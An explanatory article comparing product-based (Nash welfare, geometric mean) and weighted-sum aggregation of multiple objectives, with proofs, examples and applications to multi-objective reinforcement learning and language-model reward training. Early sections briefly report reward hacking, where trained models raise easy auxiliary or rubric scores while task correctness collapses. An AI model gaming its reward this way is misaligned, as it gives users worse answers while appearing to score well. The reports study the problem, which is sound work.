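# Combining several values by a product instead of a weighted sum

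## What does it mean to combine values by a product?

Combining values by a product means multiplying several scores to get one overall score. The more common method adds them up. The two methods differ most when one score is very low. A sum can stay high if the other scores are high enough, but a product is zero if any score is zero. Economists first used the product to describe fair bargains between people. Artificial intelligence researchers now use it when they train a system on several goals at once, hoping that the system will not give up any one goal entirely for the others.

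### Why several values have to become one score

Most decisions involve more than one value. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to balance speed against its passengers' comfort. The choice is easy if one route is both faster and smoother. Usually one route is faster and the other smoother, so somebody has to decide how much smoothness to give up to save a minute.

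Economists want any method for settling such questions to be complete and transitive, as Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on comparing the welfare of groups. A complete method ranks any two options or treats them as equal. A method is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Giving every option a single number achieves both.

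Machines need a single score more than people do. An optimizer searches the available choices for the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the score is called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned more of it more likely. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists merging objectives into one reward signal among the main challenges of training on several objectives. Each score being merged is called a component, and the feasible set is all the combinations of component scores that the available choices can produce.

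In practice, people usually combine values by adding them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes how engineers combine everything important into one additive reward, run the agent, watch what it does, and rewrite the reward if they dislike the result. The guide criticizes this process because engineers try a few reward functions without a systematic search and guess at trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as the government that owns the reservoir the agent manages.

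Merging several scores into one also loses information, and the rule for combining them determines which differences are lost. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training treats two outputs identically if their combined scores are equal, however different the outputs are. Suppose one reply scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for politeness, and another scores 5 for each. An equally weighted sum gives both replies 10. A product distinguishes them, giving 0 and 25, but it gives 16 to both (8, 2) and (4, 4), which a sum would distinguish.

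The loss that matters here is sacrifice, which happens when an optimizer chooses an option that leaves one value at or near zero, although another feasible option would have kept it well above zero. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning agent maximizes completed deliveries. Total deliveries rise, but service to some places gets worse than before, because delivering to clustered addresses is the easy way to raise the total. When the engineers increase the weight on the neglected places, the agent neglects others.

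An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can neglect one component because points are easier to earn on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a judge model scores one by one to produce a reward. If a medical rubric gives the same points for a correct decision about urgent care as for a reminder to stay hydrated, a model that maximizes expected points has no reason to prefer the decision, which takes clinical reasoning, to the reminder, which takes almost no effort. A high score on one component then makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

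*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports on language models trained with a primary reward for getting the task right and auxiliary rewards. The auxiliary scores climbed towards their maximum and the combined score kept rising, while correctness collapsed. This happened under several rules for combining the rewards, so a plain sum may not be the only cause.

### The weighted sum and the geometric mean

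Write the components as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and give each a fixed weight w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The weighted sum, which the technical literature also calls linear scalarization, is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The product is x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, and its n-th root is the geometric mean:

(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n).

Taking the root doesn't change the order of the options, so the option with the largest product also has the largest geometric mean. The root is convenient because it puts the result back on the scale of the components. For example, two scores of 4 have a product of 16 and a geometric mean of 4. When either quantity is the objective to maximize, it is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.

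Fan and colleagues give a small example in which using a product instead of a weighted sum leads to a different choice. A learning agent serves two users and can follow one of two policies, which are rules for which action to take in each situation. The first policy yields scores of 10 for user 1 and 0 for user 2, written (10, 0), and the second yields (4, 4). With equal weights, the first policy has the higher sum, 10 versus 8, but the second has the higher product, 16 versus 0.

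Different weights would fix the problem in this case. With a weight of 0.7 on user 2 and 0.3 on user 1, the weighted sums become 3 and 4. But the engineers have to know in advance which user needs help, and Fan and colleagues note that any linear rule may ignore somebody, whatever its weights.

A product can also rank an unequal policy first, because a high value can still compensate for a low one as long as every value is above zero. If the lopsided policy gave user 2 a score of 1 instead of 0, its product would be 10, still below 16. The break-even score is 1.6. At a score of 2, the product is 20 and the lopsided policy wins again, even though user 1 gets five times as much as user 2.

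Weights enter a product as exponents. The weighted geometric mean is

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ,

with weights that sum to one. In the essay *Respecting your Local Preferences*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes an agent two thirds of which wants to save the world, while the remaining third wants to play video games. Suppose that each goal's score is simply the share of the agent's time that it gets, t for the world and 1 − t for the games. The weighted sum, ⅔t + ⅓(1 − t), grows with every extra minute of world-saving, so its maximum is at t = 1 and the games get no time at all. The weighted geometric mean, t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3), is zero at both ends and largest at t = ⅔. Each goal gets time in proportion to its weight.

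Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum:

w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ.

The logarithm increases with its argument, so the same option maximizes both this form and the weighted geometric mean. This form also makes it easier to see why low scores matter so much. With equal weights, going from 1 to 2 on one component adds as much as going from 5 to 10 on another, because both are doublings. A tiny improvement to a component at 0.1 adds about a hundred times as much as the same improvement to one at 10. As a component approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and no finite gain elsewhere can make up for that.

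All of this requires scores that are not negative, because two scores of −3 multiply to 9, the same as two scores of 3. So somebody has to decide what level of each component counts as zero, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### The family of power means

The sum and the product belong to one family, which has a dial. For positive scores and a number p, the power mean is

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

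*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses this family of power means for every p from 1 downwards. At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks options exactly as an equal sum does. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the power mean is defined there as its limit, the geometric mean. As p falls without limit, the power mean approaches the smallest score, and the best option is then the one whose worst component is highest. For a given set of scores, the power mean never rises as p falls.

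The table below shows how three options compare as p changes. Where a score is zero and p is zero or less, the entry is the limit as that score shrinks to zero.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (10, 2) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, average | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| p = ½ | 2.5 | 5.24 | 4 |
| p = 0, geometric mean | 0 | 4.47 | 4 |
| p = −1, harmonic mean | 0 | 3.33 | 4 |
| p → −∞, minimum | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The option (10, 2) stays ahead of (4, 4) until p falls to about −0.35, so some rules in the family are more protective than the product. For any p above zero, a large enough score on one component can make up for a zero on the other. In the row for p = ½, for example, (10, 0) loses to (4, 4), but (17, 0) would score 4.25 and win. The product is special because p = 0 is the highest value of p at which no score can make up for a zero, and the same is true for every p below it.

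Moulin arrives at this family from three requirements on continuous rankings that treat all components alike and place an option higher when any of its scores rises. A component with the same score in two options should not affect the comparison between them. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number should not change the ranking. Moving some amount from a higher score to a lower one, so that the gap narrows and the total stays the same, should never make an option worse. Only the rankings given by the power means with p at most 1, and by their limiting case as p goes to minus infinity, meet these requirements. Moulin regards the product as a sensible compromise between the sum and the rule that gives priority to the worst-off, though these requirements do not single it out.

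### Where the idea comes from

Nash (1950) introduced the product to economics in *The Bargaining Problem*. He asked what two rational people should agree to when both can gain from a deal. He set each person's utility at zero if they fail to agree, and derived from a short list of assumptions that they should pick the deal with the largest product of utilities. The paper ends with a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets everything except the hat in return. Using the paper's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

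With the values in the same table, the largest possible sum of gains is 18, one more than in Nash's solution. One way to reach it is for Bill to give only the book in return for the pen, the toy and the knife, which leaves Bill with a gain of 18 and Jack with none. Other trades with the same sum are better for Jack, but maximizing the sum gives no reason to choose them.

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the product from two parties to many in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). In the 1990s it was used in telecommunications as proportional fairness, which shares a network's capacity among users by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their data rates. The papers by Frank Kelly and others on the University of Cambridge's *Proportional Fairness* page date from 1997 to 1999. Garrabrant's essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) groups Nash's bargaining solution with a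 rule for sizing bets and several other techniques because they all tend to maximize an expected logarithm.

Multiplying reward signals to train language models is more recent. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained models to be both helpful and harmless by adding the logarithms of the estimated probabilities that a reply is good in each respect, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to redesign candidate drug molecules, using the geometric mean of several property scores as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes multiplying pass-or-fail criteria within each group, then adding the results across groups.

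### What the components stand for

The components have represented different things over time. For Nash they were people's utilities. Fan and colleagues also treat them as users to whom an agent should be fair, but note that they could equally be criteria such as cost and time. Kim and colleagues let them represent population groups, stakeholders in a company or abstract differences in values. In Garrabrant's video-game example they are the conflicting goals of one agent. In language-model training they are often the outputs of reward models, trained models that score another model's text for some quality.

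The arithmetic is the same in every case, but the reasons for using it differ. Nash's argument is about two people who can each refuse a deal and whose satisfactions have no common unit. A reward model cannot refuse a deal, so multiplying its score by others needs a different justification. Wang and colleagues argue that if a reply's being good in one respect is independent of its being good in another, the product of the probabilities is the probability that the reply is good in all respects. This argument does not apply to people's welfare, because welfare is not a probability.

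Fairness also applies less clearly when the values don't belong to separate people. An agent that leaves user 2 with nothing has arguably wronged somebody, but one that leaves a reward for brevity at zero may have wronged nobody. If the reward measures brevity badly, ignoring it could even be right. It is stranger still to ask whether an agent that never plays video games has been unfair to a third of itself, and it is not obvious that a theory of bargaining between strangers applies to that question.

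## What exactly does a product guarantee that a weighted sum does not?

Maximizing a product gives two guarantees. The weak guarantee is that if any available option puts every component above zero, the option with the largest product does too. The strong guarantee is that each component keeps at least a fixed share of the highest level it could have reached, but this holds only if the agent can also mix its options, for example by splitting money or time between them. A weighted sum gives neither guarantee, because the two rules allow different amounts of one component to be given up for a gain in another.

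### How each rule trades one component for another

In a weighted sum of two components, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, losing one unit of component 1 lowers the sum by w₁, and gaining one unit of component 2 raises it by w₂. An agent that maximizes the sum will therefore give up a unit of component 1 whenever it gets more than w₁/w₂ units of component 2. This exchange rate is the same when component 1 is 100 as when it is 0.1, so the agent will trade away the last unit of a value on the same terms as any other unit.

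Whether the agent gives up all of component 1 depends on the shape of the frontier, the set of feasible options at which no component can rise unless another falls. With diminishing returns, the frontier curves. Each further unit of component 1 the agent gives up yields less of component 2, and at some point the swap stops being worthwhile. On a flat frontier, the exchange rate is constant, so if one swap is worth making, every later one is too. The agent then stops only at a corner, where it has no component 1 left to swap.

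Garrabrant's agent divides its time between saving the world and playing video games. Its frontier is flat, so maximizing a weighted sum leaves no time for games. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, point out that the one exception on such a frontier is when the weights are equal, because every point then has the same weighted sum.

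Flat frontiers are common, because anyone who divides a budget among uses that pay off in proportion to the money faces one. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) starts from an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organization of their choice. Suppose taxpayers could list every organization they approve of, and the government then maximized their total satisfaction, measuring each taxpayer's satisfaction by the money that goes to organizations on their list. All the money would go to whichever organization was on the most lists. Anyone who had not listed it would get nothing for taking part.

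The problem gets worse when one component is much easier to raise than the others. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) gives the example of Cookie Monster. If he gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, maximizing the sum means spending almost everything on cookies for him. Averages used to judge results have a similar weakness. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) point out that when several parties share one decision, their average score can improve while one party's result gets much worse.

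A product has no fixed exchange rate. Write G for the geometric mean of n positive components, so that log G = (log x₁ + … + log xₙ)/n. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives (1/G) × ∂G/∂xᵢ = 1/(n xᵢ), and therefore

∂G/∂xᵢ = (1/n) × G/xᵢ.

A small improvement to a component thus raises the geometric mean at a rate of 1/n times the mean divided by that component. With unequal weights, wᵢ takes the place of 1/n. Dividing the rate for component 1 by the rate for component 2 gives the exchange rate between them:

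(w₁/w₂) × (x₂/x₁).

With a product, the rate at which the agent will trade one component for another depends on their current levels as well as their weights. Suppose the weights are equal and component 2 stands at 10. To make up for a small loss in component 1, the agent needs an equal gain in component 2 if component 1 also stands at 10, a gain 10 times as large if component 1 stands at 1, and a gain 1,000 times as large if it stands at 0.01. This ratio rises without limit as component 1 approaches zero.

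### The weak guarantee: no avoidable zeros

Suppose some feasible option makes every component positive. Its product is positive, while any option with a zero component has a product of zero, so an option with a zero component cannot maximize the product. The same argument works for a weighted product if every weight is positive.

This holds for a feasible set of any shape, as long as a maximizer exists. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024), a paper on fairness in collective decisions, gives an example with no maximizer, in which one person may receive any fraction of a good less than the whole, so there is always a slightly better option. This problem doesn't arise if the feasible set is bounded and includes its own edges.

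The more serious condition is that an option with every component positive must exist. If two people want the same indivisible item, giving it to one of them results in (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both have a product of zero, so the product can't rank them above (0, 0), where neither person gets the item. One repair, which *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) adopts, is to first maximize the number of non-zero components and then maximize their product.

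Mixing options removes the difficulty. An equal mixture of each component's best option gives all n components at least 1/n of their best levels, so every component that can be positive is positive in the mixture. As Ebadian and colleagues note, the product's maximizer must then make every component positive too.

Even where it applies, the weak guarantee only keeps each component above zero. A component at 0.000001 satisfies it, though most people would probably say that a value at that level had been sacrificed.

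### The strong guarantee: a share of the best attainable level

The strong guarantee requires non-negative components and a convex feasible set. A set is convex if every mixture of any two options in it is also in it. Splitting a budget or a working day usually gives such a set. Choosing between options by lottery does too, but the guarantee then covers average scores, not the result of a single draw. Ebadian and colleagues show that a slightly looser condition is enough, namely that for every mixture, some feasible option is at least as good on every component.

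Let u* be the option that maximizes the weighted product, with positive weights that sum to one, and let y be any other feasible option. Now move a small fraction t of the way from u* towards y, so that component i becomes (1 − t)uᵢ* + t yᵢ. Convexity makes this mixture feasible. At t = 0, the logarithm of the weighted product changes at the rate

w₁(y₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + wₙ(yₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ*.

This rate cannot be positive, because a small step towards y would then beat u*, which is already the best option. Since the weights sum to one, rearranging gives

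w₁y₁/u₁* + … + wₙyₙ/uₙ* ≤ 1 for every feasible y.

None of the terms on the left is negative, so none of them can exceed 1 on its own. That means uᵢ* ≥ wᵢyᵢ for every component i and every feasible y, including the option at which component i is highest. Each component therefore keeps at least its weight times its best attainable level. (If components could be negative, a negative term could make room for another above 1, and the last step would fail.)

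Each (yᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ* in the inequality is the proportional change in a component when switching from u* to y, and the weighted average of these changes is never above zero. Frank Kelly's work brought this property, called proportional fairness, to communication networks. Conversely, if an option u* satisfies the inequality, no feasible y has a larger product. This is because the weighted average of the ratios yᵢ/uᵢ* is then at most 1, and their weighted geometric mean is never larger than their weighted average.

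Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to split among three values, A, B and C, which yield 10, 2 and 1 points per unit of budget. With equal weights, the sum of the scores is largest when the whole budget goes to A. If the budget shares are a, b and c, the product of the scores is 10a × 2b × c = 20abc, which is largest when all three shares are ⅓.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
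| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal-weight product | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 0.74 |

Each value ends up with exactly one third of the most it could have had, so the product cannot guarantee more than this in general. The yields don't affect the split, so if A yielded ten billion points per unit, as Cookie Monster might, it would still get a third of the budget. But this protection leaves the agent with less than half of what it could have achieved, as measured by the weighted sum.

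Components often do better than their guaranteed share. In an example by Brandl and colleagues, two donors each give one unit of money to a common fund that can support two projects, a and b. Donor 1 gets one point per unit spent on a and nothing from b. Donor 2 gets one point per unit spent on a and three per unit spent on b. Maximizing the sum puts both units on b, so donor 1 scores 0 and donor 2 scores 6. Maximizing the product puts 1.5 units on a and 0.5 on b, so donor 1 scores 1.5 and donor 2 scores 3. Donor 2 gets exactly half of its best possible score, but donor 1 gets three quarters of its own, because donor 2 also benefits from project a.

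Brandl and colleagues weight each donor by the size of their contribution and prove that the fund always divides into individual shares, each spent only on projects that its donor values. In this case all of donor 1's money goes to a, and donor 2's is split evenly. A component's weight can therefore be read as the share of the budget reserved for that component, which may also gain from the shares reserved for others.

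### When there are many values

With equal weights, the guaranteed share is 1/n. For people dividing goods, *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) states this as each of n people getting at least 1/n of the value they would get from having everything. That is 50% for two people, 5% for 20 and 1% for 100. An agent with 100 values could therefore leave each at 1% of its potential and still meet the guarantee.

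How close the result comes to that minimum depends on how much raising one value lowers the others. The result equals the minimum in the budget example, where every unit spent on one value is unavailable for the others and returns never diminish. If the feasible scores of two values fill a quarter circle, with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, maximizing the product gives each value about 0.71 of its best level, above the guaranteed 0.5.

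Some of the product's protection does not weaken as the number of components grows. With equal weights, Ebadian and colleagues prove that no feasible option can more than double one component while lowering at most one other. If one did, the doubled component's ratio yᵢ/uᵢ* would be above 2, and the n − 2 components that did not fall would each have a ratio of at least 1. The ratios would then sum to more than n, but by the inequality their sum is at most n. So a component can be at 1% of its potential only if more than doubling it would lower at least two others.

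The same kind of argument gives a guarantee for groups of components. If 10 of 20 components would all gain from some option, switching to that option cannot more than double every one of them. Brandl and colleagues report a similar result for public budgets, where at least 30% of the money goes to a set of projects if 30% of the people care only about that set.

### What fails when the agent cannot mix

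Without mixing, the strong guarantee can fail badly. Suppose an agent has only two options, (1, 1) and (0.01, 101). The products are 1 and 1.01, so the agent picks the second option and component 1 loses 99% of its value. The weak guarantee still holds because 0.01 is above zero, but the strong guarantee would have kept component 1 at 0.5 or higher.

This happens because the factor by which a product changes depends only on the factors by which its components change. Dividing one component by 100 and multiplying another by 100 leaves the product unchanged, and multiplying by 101 instead increases it. Choosing by the lowest component alone would have given (1, 1).

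If the agent could mix the two options, the best mixture would be close to half and half, with scores of about 0.505 and 51. Component 1 would keep slightly more than half of its best level, as the guarantee requires. The mixture's product is nearly 26, far above that of either option alone, so the agent would not choose the lopsided one.

Maximizing the product can still guarantee a weaker form of proportionality when goods can't be divided. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) studies n people sharing whole goods, such as places on courses, where each person's score is the sum of their scores for the goods they get. Giving everyone an exact 1/n share is impossible in general, so the paper uses proportionality up to k goods, which means that each person would reach 1/n of their score for all the goods if they received at most k more. Maximizing the product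 achieves this with k = 1 whenever some allocation gives everyone a positive score. Among rules that maximize a continuous function that rises with every score, the product is the only one that achieves it for any fixed k.

Suppose two people share 101 identical goods, each worth 1.1 to the first person and 1 to the second. Maximizing the sum fails this test because it gives all 101 goods to the first person, and the second would need 51 of them to reach half of the total. The shortfall grows with the number of goods. Maximizing the product splits the goods 51 to 50, so whoever gets 50 is half a good short. Being short by at most one good can still be a large loss if that good is very valuable, such as a house.

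Trained neural networks are a harder case because there is usually no way to combine two sets of network parameters into a third whose scores lie halfway between theirs. *FedHV* (2026), which uses a sum of logarithms to train models on several objectives, notes that the scores a network can reach generally form a non-convex set, and that its convergence proof does not establish a global optimum. It therefore claims only a local version of the inequality, which covers small changes to the trained network. A very different network might still be much better for a neglected component, so multiplying rewards during training doesn't by itself guarantee the 1/n share.

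### Could well-chosen weights do the same?

On a convex feasible set, the option u* that maximizes the product also maximizes some weighted sum. The inequality above gives the weights, λᵢ = wᵢ/uᵢ* for each component i. With these weights, every feasible option has a weighted sum of at most 1, and u* scores w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. An engineer might therefore object that the product is unnecessary, because if a sum neglects some value, one can raise its weight until the neglect stops.

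Garrabrant reaches the same conclusion by rescaling. Multiplying a component by a constant doesn't change which option has the largest product, so one can rescale every component to equal 1 at the product's optimum. At that point, a small change in any direction has the same effect on the average score as on the average logarithm, and the product's optimum maximizes the average too. More generally, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates a standard theorem that, under convexity, every point on the frontier is optimal for some weighted sum.

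The objection is right that the weights exist, but they depend on u*, the answer the engineer was looking for. In the budget example they are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and finding them requires already knowing that the scores should be 3.33, 0.67 and 0.33. An engineer could instead start from a guess at the scores and keep resetting each weight to wᵢ divided by the component's current level. Those weights are the slopes of the logarithm of the weighted product, so this engineer would be maximizing the product one step at a time.

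The right weights can also fail to determine the split. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, each unit of budget adds one point to the sum wherever it goes, so every split ties, including the one that gives everything to A. If the first weight rises from 0.1 to 0.101, the whole budget goes to A. If the weights stay the same and C becomes 10% more productive, the whole budget goes to C, while maximizing the product still gives each a third. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that for almost every choice of weights, all the optima of a weighted sum have the same scores. On a flat frontier like this one, almost every choice of weights therefore gives the whole budget to just one of the three.

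A corner can be an acceptable outcome. With Brandl's two donors, the sum ties when donor 1 has twice the weight of donor 2. Below that ratio donor 1 gets nothing, but above it all the money goes to project a and both donors get 2. Somebody who knew the projects well could reasonably set the ratio at 3 and be happy with the result. But on a flat frontier, the engineer can't choose weights that reliably pick out a compromise between the corners.

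On a non-convex frontier, the right weights may not exist. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested this on an artificial design problem with two costs, each between 0 and 1. He sampled 10,001 points on a non-convex frontier and tried 99 weightings from 0.01 to 0.99. The weighted sum chose one of the two ends every time. At each end one cost is 0 and the other is 1, so whatever the weights, one of the ends has a weighted sum of at most 0.5. That is lower than at the balanced point, where both costs, and therefore their weighted sum, are about 0.56.

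Frommann also converted each cost c into a desirability score, 1 − c², and maximized the weighted geometric mean of the two scores. This rule avoided the ends of the frontier and mostly chose points near the balanced compromise. Frommann points out that this is partly due to the conversion, which gives a cost of 1 a score of exactly zero and so rules out both ends in advance. Other rules can also reach points near the compromise. One based mainly on the largest weighted cost reached almost the whole frontier.

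How often this matters in practice depends on how much the values conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method for evolving the software around an AI agent with several objectives. It repeats the usual warning that a weighted sum can miss whole regions of a non-convex frontier, but adds that this matters only when the objectives trade off against each other. In its search on the benchmark SecRepoBench, the early frontier held two candidates. By the last generation, one candidate was best on both objectives, and any weighted sum with positive weights would have picked it.

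## Why would anyone choose a product over a sum?

The main reason to multiply scores is that they often have no common unit. Adding two people's satisfaction requires an exchange rate between them, and multiplying does not. A theorem supports this reason, and another supports the main reason to add scores, which is consistency. If a group reasons about risk by the same axioms as its members, and adopts their preference whenever they all agree, it has to rank its options by a weighted sum.

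### Nash's axioms

Nash measured utility by the gambles a person would accept. If someone values a bicycle as much as a coin toss between a car and nothing, the bicycle is worth half as much as the car. This method doesn't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. Nash set the zero at the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they reach no agreement, and left the unit arbitrary. He then used four axioms to find a rule that picks one deal from any convex feasible set.

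| Axiom | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other deal is better for both people | Always walking away without a deal |
| Symmetry | If swapping the two people leaves the feasible set unchanged, both gain equally | Giving the first person whatever they want |
| Scale invariance | Changing the unit of one person's utility does not change the deal | Maximizing the sum of the gains |
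| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing deals that they would not have chosen does not change the deal | Giving both people the same fraction of their best possible gain |

Maximizing the product of the gains is the only rule that satisfies all four. In the proof, Nash rescales both utilities so that the deal with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have a sum above 2, because some mixture of that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. He then adds imaginary deals until the feasible set is a large square, symmetric between the two people, with one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. In this square, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By independence, removing the imaginary deals can't change the choice, and by scale invariance, the original units lead to the same deal.

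Scale invariance is the axiom that excludes the sum. In Nash's barter between Bill and Jack, suppose we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 11. Jack's preferences stay the same, but the largest sum now requires Bill to give away all five of his goods for nothing. The deal with the largest product doesn't change. Bill still gains 12 from it, and Jack's gain is now 55 instead of 5. Apart from ties, maximizing the sum satisfies the other three axioms, and so does maximizing the lower of the two gains. So the choice between these rules and the product depends on whether the units of utility mean anything.

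The most disputed axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two people share a budget of 1, and each gains one point per unit, so maximizing the product gives each of them 0.5. Then a new law caps the second person's gain at 0.5. The cap removes only deals they would not have chosen, so under Nash's axiom each still gets 0.5. But the second person now gets the most they could, while the first gets only half of their maximum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, cite an old objection that a change in the best a person can hope for might reasonably change the deal. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives both people the same fraction of their best possible gain, so here they would gain ⅔ and ⅓.

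Under a weaker axiom that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find compelling, removing an option should not matter if some other option is better for everyone. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies that axiom, so it can't single out the product. The dispute over Nash's stronger version gives no reason to prefer a sum either, because maximizing a sum satisfies that version too.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* later derives the same rule with Pareto optimality replaced by individual rationality, the requirement that each person gain something from the deal. This requirement is closer to the worry about sacrifice, because it forbids deals that leave somebody at zero. Anyone who accepts it along with symmetry, scale invariance and independence has to maximize the product.

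### Harsanyi's theorem

The best case for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. His theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They are complete and transitive. If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, with the rest of the gamble unchanged. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
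- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The group respects unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group.

It follows that the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The problem is to find x, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

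The group can choose between two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which coin toss the group uses, so by unanimity the group can't care either. Since the group values a gamble at its average utility, x must equal the group's utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry".

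Now let w be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. An apple is as good for Ann as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut in any case. By unanimity, the group's utility for "apple and coconut" is therefore a × w. The same reasoning gives s × v for "coconut and strawberry", where v is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. So

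x = w × a + v × s,

which is a weighted sum.

A group that maximizes a product has to violate at least one of the premises, and which one depends on whether it multiplies before or after averaging over chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who would rather give up a premise. Some accept unanimity for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles, and others reject the axiom about equal chances. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, which accepts the theorem but denies that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem describe preferences among gambles and may not measure how well off anyone is.

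The theorem also does not determine the weights. Somebody still has to decide how much a banana for Ann matters compared with a banana for Bob, which is the comparison Nash avoided. On a flat frontier, almost any choice of weights gives everything to one person. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* accepts this sort of consequence. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea of building an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.) The essay argues against adding a term for equality to such an AI's goals, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind the term. It also warns that intuitions about sharing good things may not apply to sharing utility. For example, if a second loaf of bread is worth less to a person than the first, maximizing the sum of utilities already favours sharing the bread.

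In a single decision with a convex feasible set, the two theorems can lead to the same choice, because the option with the largest product also has the largest weighted sum for some set of weights. They conflict when the options change, because Harsanyi's premises require the same weights in every decision, while the weights implied by maximizing a product change with the feasible set. For example, suppose an agent splits a budget equally among three values. If one value becomes twice as easy to produce, it still gets a third of the budget, which amounts to halving the weight of each of its points. A critic could call this inconsistent because a point is worth as much as before, though a defender could answer that the size of a point was never meaningful.

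### A scale on which utilitarians and egalitarians agree

Garrabrant argues for the product by starting from its two rivals, utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Someone must choose for a group from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they are. A utilitarian maximizes the average utility over everyone they might be, while an egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximizes the utility of the worst-off person.

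The utilitarian needs to know the probability of being each person and the scale of each person's utility. Zero points don't matter, because adding a constant to somebody's utility changes the average by the same amount for every option. The egalitarian needs the zero points and scales to tell who is worst off, but doesn't need the probabilities. Garrabrant thinks people might be able to work out the probabilities and the zero points, but has no independent way to find the scales.

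When utility scales are badly chosen, maximizing the sum (the utilitarian rule) or the lowest score (the egalitarian rule) can give nearly all the resources to one person, a "utility monster". The utilitarian rule favors Cookie Monster, who gets a lot of utility from each cookie. The egalitarian rule favors Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and whose utility can never rise more than a tiny amount above zero. He is always the worst-off, so nearly all the resources go to raising his utility imperceptibly. Suppose a unit of budget yields 1,000 points for Cookie Monster and 1 for Oscar. Maximizing the sum gives Cookie Monster the whole budget, maximizing the lower score gives Oscar 99.9% of it, and maximizing the product with equal weights gives each of them half.

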